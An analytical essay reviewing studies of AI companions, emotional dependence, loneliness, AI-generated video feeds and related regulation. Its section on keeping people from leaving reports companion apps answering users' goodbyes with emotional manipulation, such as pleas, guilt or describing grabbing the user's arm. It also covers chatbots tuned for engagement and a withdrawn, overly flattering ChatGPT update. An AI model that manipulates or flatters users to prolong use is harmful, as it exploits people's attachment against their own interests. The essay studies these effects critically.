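Generative AI can write a story or make a picture for one person and follow a conversation wherever that person takes it, without running out of material. A cigarette, by contrast, is much the same for every smoker, and a video feed can only choose among existing clips. AI companions are chatbots that companies design for ongoing emotional relationships. Someone who tells one about a bad day at work gets a sympathetic reply about that particular day, at any hour.

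In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that AI companions provoke unusually strong attachment because they combine qualities that people otherwise find separately. A friend understands but may be busy or critical, while a dog is always there and never critical but can't talk through a problem. An AI companion answers, seems to understand, agrees and is always available. It can also appear to need its user, which gives people a reason to look after it.

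Some of his best evidence comes from surveys of users of Replika, a popular companion app. They felt closer to their companion than to anyone they knew except a close family member, and they expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology, though less than the loss of a pet. This partly supports claim 1, that technology can draw a stronger response than anything natural, since these users ranked a chatbot above their friends. But surveys of current users leave out everyone who tried Replika and found it dull.

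Defenders reply that AI companions help lonely people, and those who doubt the danger add that the novelty wears off. In a 2025 survey of American teenagers that De Freitas cites, 72% had used a companion at least once but only 13% used one daily. About 31% found conversations with AI at least as satisfying as those with friends.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

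People used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and this hardly changed over the month. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Even if ChatGPT in 2025 was a superstimulus, most people could stop using it after about five minutes. However, participants had a set task and, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), received $100 for completing the study, so they may have treated the conversations as work.

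Average use was 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Speaking may take longer than typing and reading, so comparing the two voices is fairer. People used the expressive voice about 11% longer than the neutral one.

Loneliness fell slightly during the trial, and so did time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day finished the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But the researchers didn't assign how long people used it, and someone having a bad month may both talk to a chatbot more and feel lonelier, without either causing the other.

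The assigned topics had small and mixed effects. Compared with people who could talk about anything, those who discussed personal matters ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which also depended on the topic.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) draws a more worrying conclusion from the same trial. Participants said at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. The paper treats their answers as evidence that brief, routine use can draw people towards AI for emotional support, so they can become dependent without seeking out an AI companion. That is plausible, but a stated preference for AI doesn't show that someone has given up on friends.

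### Making a chatbot warmer or colder

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing a single design feature in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers, several from the UK AI Security Institute, used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a language model's internal calculations to push its replies in one direction. Adding the full vector made the model joke, claim feelings and experiences, and show a personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

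They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions. Each participant talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about emotional and personal matters or about politics. Most answers were on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
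| How helpful | No clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional health after the month | No clear difference |

The warm versions lost most of their advantage in appeal, but people became more attached. Their sadness at parting grew by about two points a week overall, and slightly faster with the warm versions. They also felt less understood as the weeks passed. Kirk and colleagues interpret these changes as wanting separating from liking, as Berridge and Robinson found in rats.

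However, the separation was modest, and about half of the lost advantage came from people growing to like the cold versions more. Sadness also rose with every version, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Because the researchers set the schedule, the trial measured what people said they wanted, not whether they used the chatbot more than they had planned.

One test measured behaviour by letting participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, which 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as in a second trial, in which 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials.

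Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants showed signs of dependency, meaning that they wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers sorted people into four groups by their trends in wanting and liking, and random ups and downs would put about a quarter of people in each group. The difference between versions of the chatbot is more informative. The warm versions put about one extra person in every 23 into the dependency group, or one in every 11 when the conversations were also emotional.

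People found a moderately warm version most appealing. They liked the warmest one less and became less attached to it, much as Ross-Smith's gull chicks pecked less at the thickest rods. Giving the model access to earlier conversations did not change how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. This is surprising if personalisation is the main danger, although a month of short conversations gives a chatbot little to remember.

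### Relief from loneliness

An AI companion can make someone feel less lonely for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a week-long experiment in which loneliness was about 7.6 points lower after a daily conversation than before it, from a starting average of 36.6. People had expected a smaller benefit. According to De Freitas, who ran the experiment with colleagues, the companion relieved loneliness as much as talking to a human stranger did, and more than watching YouTube did. But the relief did not build up from one session to the next.

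Longer trials with a comparison group are less encouraging. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial of 296 first-semester students. Each day, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted with a supportive AI "friend", and others wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Chatting with the AI eased loneliness no more than journaling did. Loneliness fell only among those who texted another student, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

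De Freitas objects that the paired students had first met briefly in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both could explain part of the gap. The psychologist Nicholas Epley suggested to Fortune (2026) that the gap exists because talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense that another person knows them. A fellow student can also introduce someone to other students.

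In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives, but they may have differed from the others to begin with.

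These trials recruited ordinary volunteers, most of whom had no strong wish for an AI companion, so the results may not apply well to the people most at risk or those with the most to gain. In one survey that De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. Nobody can verify these reports, but if even a few are true, that would matter more than a small change in average loneliness.

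*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen on their own to use Character.AI, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users spent less time with other people. Since this was not an experiment, another possible explanation is that people who are losing touch with friends turn to chatbots. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 (25%) had stopped using chatbots altogether, and the share could be higher among the 743 who did not respond. This figure is more useful than the well-being result for judging claim 4, the forecast that most people will give up what they value for consumption.

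### Keeping people from leaving

Unlike video feeds, companion apps can try to talk users out of leaving, because some users say goodbye first. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps respond. A language model played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye, 200 times per app. The companion's reply to the goodbye contained emotional manipulation in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. There were no such replies on the sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation designed for wellness.

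They then measured the effect on 1,161 American adults. Each person talked with an experimental companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell when instructed, and received one of six replies. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Companion's reply to the farewell | Average seconds before leaving | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
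| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |

This experiment provides some of the cleanest evidence for claim 3, that deliberate design features cause a material part of people's excess use. Only one message differed between the groups, and the extra time came after people had said they were leaving. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained why they stayed. In a sample of those who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to go, and many remained polite even when the chatbot pretended to hold them by the arm. The main weakness is that the researchers told people when to say goodbye, so participants weren't leaving because they had somewhere else to be.

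The effect on total use is probably small. In two collections of chats with modern companions, about 12% of conversations included a farewell. If 37% of farewells met with manipulation, the average across the five apps that used it, and each manipulative reply added 44 seconds, the average of the five in the table, the extra time per conversation would be

0.12 × 0.37 × 44 ≈ 2 seconds

It would be about 8 seconds for long conversations, in which around half of people say goodbye. De Freitas predicts that manipulative farewells would work better on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year, because such a user has more reason to feel guilty. But the people in the experiment were strangers to the companion, and guilt had no effect on them. Manipulative farewells could also drive people away, since in a further experiment they made people more inclined to stop using the app.

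It is also unclear how often companies intended these replies. Users create the characters on several of the apps, and a language model playing a possessive boyfriend may object to a goodbye even if nobody asked for that. But Flourish's record suggests that companies could prevent such replies.

### Figures on reliance, and the rules

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would be 1.2 million of the 800 million users it then had. Anthropic reported the same year that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude involved emotional support or similar personal matters, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Both companies used their own automated classifiers, and outsiders can't check the results. The figures are also for general assistants, and people who choose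 a companion app are presumably more attached.

Surveys find more people using AI in this way. In Kirk and colleagues' sample, a third of people had used AI for company or comfort in the previous year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of them used a general assistant such as ChatGPT. People can use a chatbot for support without depending on it, and questionnaires for AI dependence have the same problems as those for social media. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that measures based on time and dependence did not match young adults' own accounts of their use.

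Some laws now address dependence on companions. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that they aren't talking to a human. Legislators removed a restriction on unpredictable rewards from an earlier draft. New York requires a reminder every three hours that the companion isn't human. In December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a ban on obstructing users who want to leave, which would cover the farewell appeals. The reminders will probably do less than this ban, since TikTok's prompt after 60 minutes reduced teenagers' use by only about 1%.

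### Sora and Vibes

Two large companies launched feeds of AI-generated video in September 2025. One was OpenAI's Sora app, which let people create short videos with sound (*Sora 2 is here*, 2025). It reached first place in Apple's App Store in October. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the app grew to about a million users and then fell to around 500,000. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* describes these as daily users.

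Sora's monthly downloads also fell, from about 3.3 million in November to one million in February, according to Sacra's *Why Sora failed*. In early December the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that people spent 13 minutes a day on Sora, compared with 90 on TikTok. OpenAI closed the app on 26 April 2026.

Fading interest was only one reason for the closure. Sora cost about a million dollars a day to run, had copyright problems, and used computing power that OpenAI wanted for coding and business products. It still had 4.7 million monthly users in March, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026), while the Chinese app Kling had 7.8 million. But Kling is mainly a tool for making videos, so its popularity doesn't show that people want to watch a feed of them. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that OpenAI may bring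 Sora back.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, found a feed of ordinary videos harder to resist. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he began using TikTok to learn about it for Sora, got "addicted", and deleted it after three hours on the couch one Saturday.

Meta's feed, Vibes, started inside its Meta AI app. Çelebi (2025), in *Meta AI app surges past 2.7 million daily users*, reports that daily installations rose from under 200,000 to 300,000 within weeks of the feed's launch. But people may have downloaded the app for its chatbot, or because they could not get an invitation to Sora. Meta was testing a separate Vibes app by February, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026), and the database AppGoblin's *Vibes* still listed it in July. Neither installations nor a listing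 shows how many people come back or how long they watch.

Sora's record is good evidence that generating videos does not by itself make a feed irresistible, but it is weaker evidence about AI video in general, because people watch a lot of it elsewhere. Sherwood News found that four of the top ten YouTube channels by subscribers in one summer ranking posted only AI-generated videos. YouTube and TikTok can mix AI videos with other videos and have years of data on what each viewer watches. Sora had to build an audience from nothing, and its free users could make only about five ten-second videos a day.

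Sora mostly showed viewers clips that other users had requested, whereas people who fear generated feeds have in mind one that creates each video for a single viewer, measures the reaction and adjusts the next video accordingly. No public trial of such a feed seems to exist.

### Optimising directly against people

Scientists have optimized images to excite single brain cells. In 2019 Carlos Ponce and colleagues showed computer-generated images to monkeys, recorded how strongly a neuron in the visual system fired, and used the images that drew the strongest responses to generate the next set. After many rounds, the images made neurons fire more than the natural pictures tested did. The same year Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used a computer model of the monkey visual system to design such images, which raised firing roughly 40% above the highest level natural pictures had produced.

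In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues did something similar in people, using a language model to find sentences that would strongly activate the brain's language areas. Brain scans of new volunteers confirmed that the sentences worked. Unusual sentences worked best, but people wouldn't find them hard to stop reading. All three experiments support claim 1 only in a narrow sense, because a neuron's firing or a brain area's activity can rise without the person or animal wanting more.

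A commercial experiment used a measure much closer to wanting. In 2023 Robert Irvine and colleagues at Chai trained a second model to predict which chatbot replies would keep people talking. The companion wrote several replies to each message, and the second model chose among them. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. The original chatbot was weak by today's standards, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The researchers did not report whether users were glad of the extra time, and people would also talk longer with a companion that was simply better company.

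Companies can also optimise for approval and get a product that people dislike. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that made it too flattering, and said it had relied too much on short-term feedback, such as users' ratings of individual replies. Kirk and colleagues' participants liked warm versions most in the first session, which suggests that a company that trains its models on first impressions will choose more warmth than people want after a month.

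### Forecasts about stronger systems

The companions tested were limited, and future ones may be much more compelling. Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, which is much smaller than the leading models. It had no face or voice, and participants talked to it for a few minutes a day for only a month. A companion that remembered years of someone's life and appeared on video might affect people differently, and its user would lose more by leaving.

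However, if a feed generates videos for one viewer who watches 200 clips a day, it gets only 200 uncertain signals a day about what that person likes. TikTok can learn from a billion people's reactions to existing videos and discard the great majority that fail. A generator could also learn general lessons from other viewers, but it would have to produce something better than the best videos people have already uploaded. That may well become possible as video models improve and get cheaper, but Sora's short life is not enough to estimate when.

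Kirk and colleagues tested 100 chatbots from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to adding 0.28 of the steering vector they used to vary this behaviour, and people became most attached at about 0.5. If companies continue in this direction, their models will therefore become more attractive for a while and then less so. But the peak is an average over many people. A model that could detect how much warmth each user likes, and adjust as that person tired of it, might avoid the decline that the trial found.
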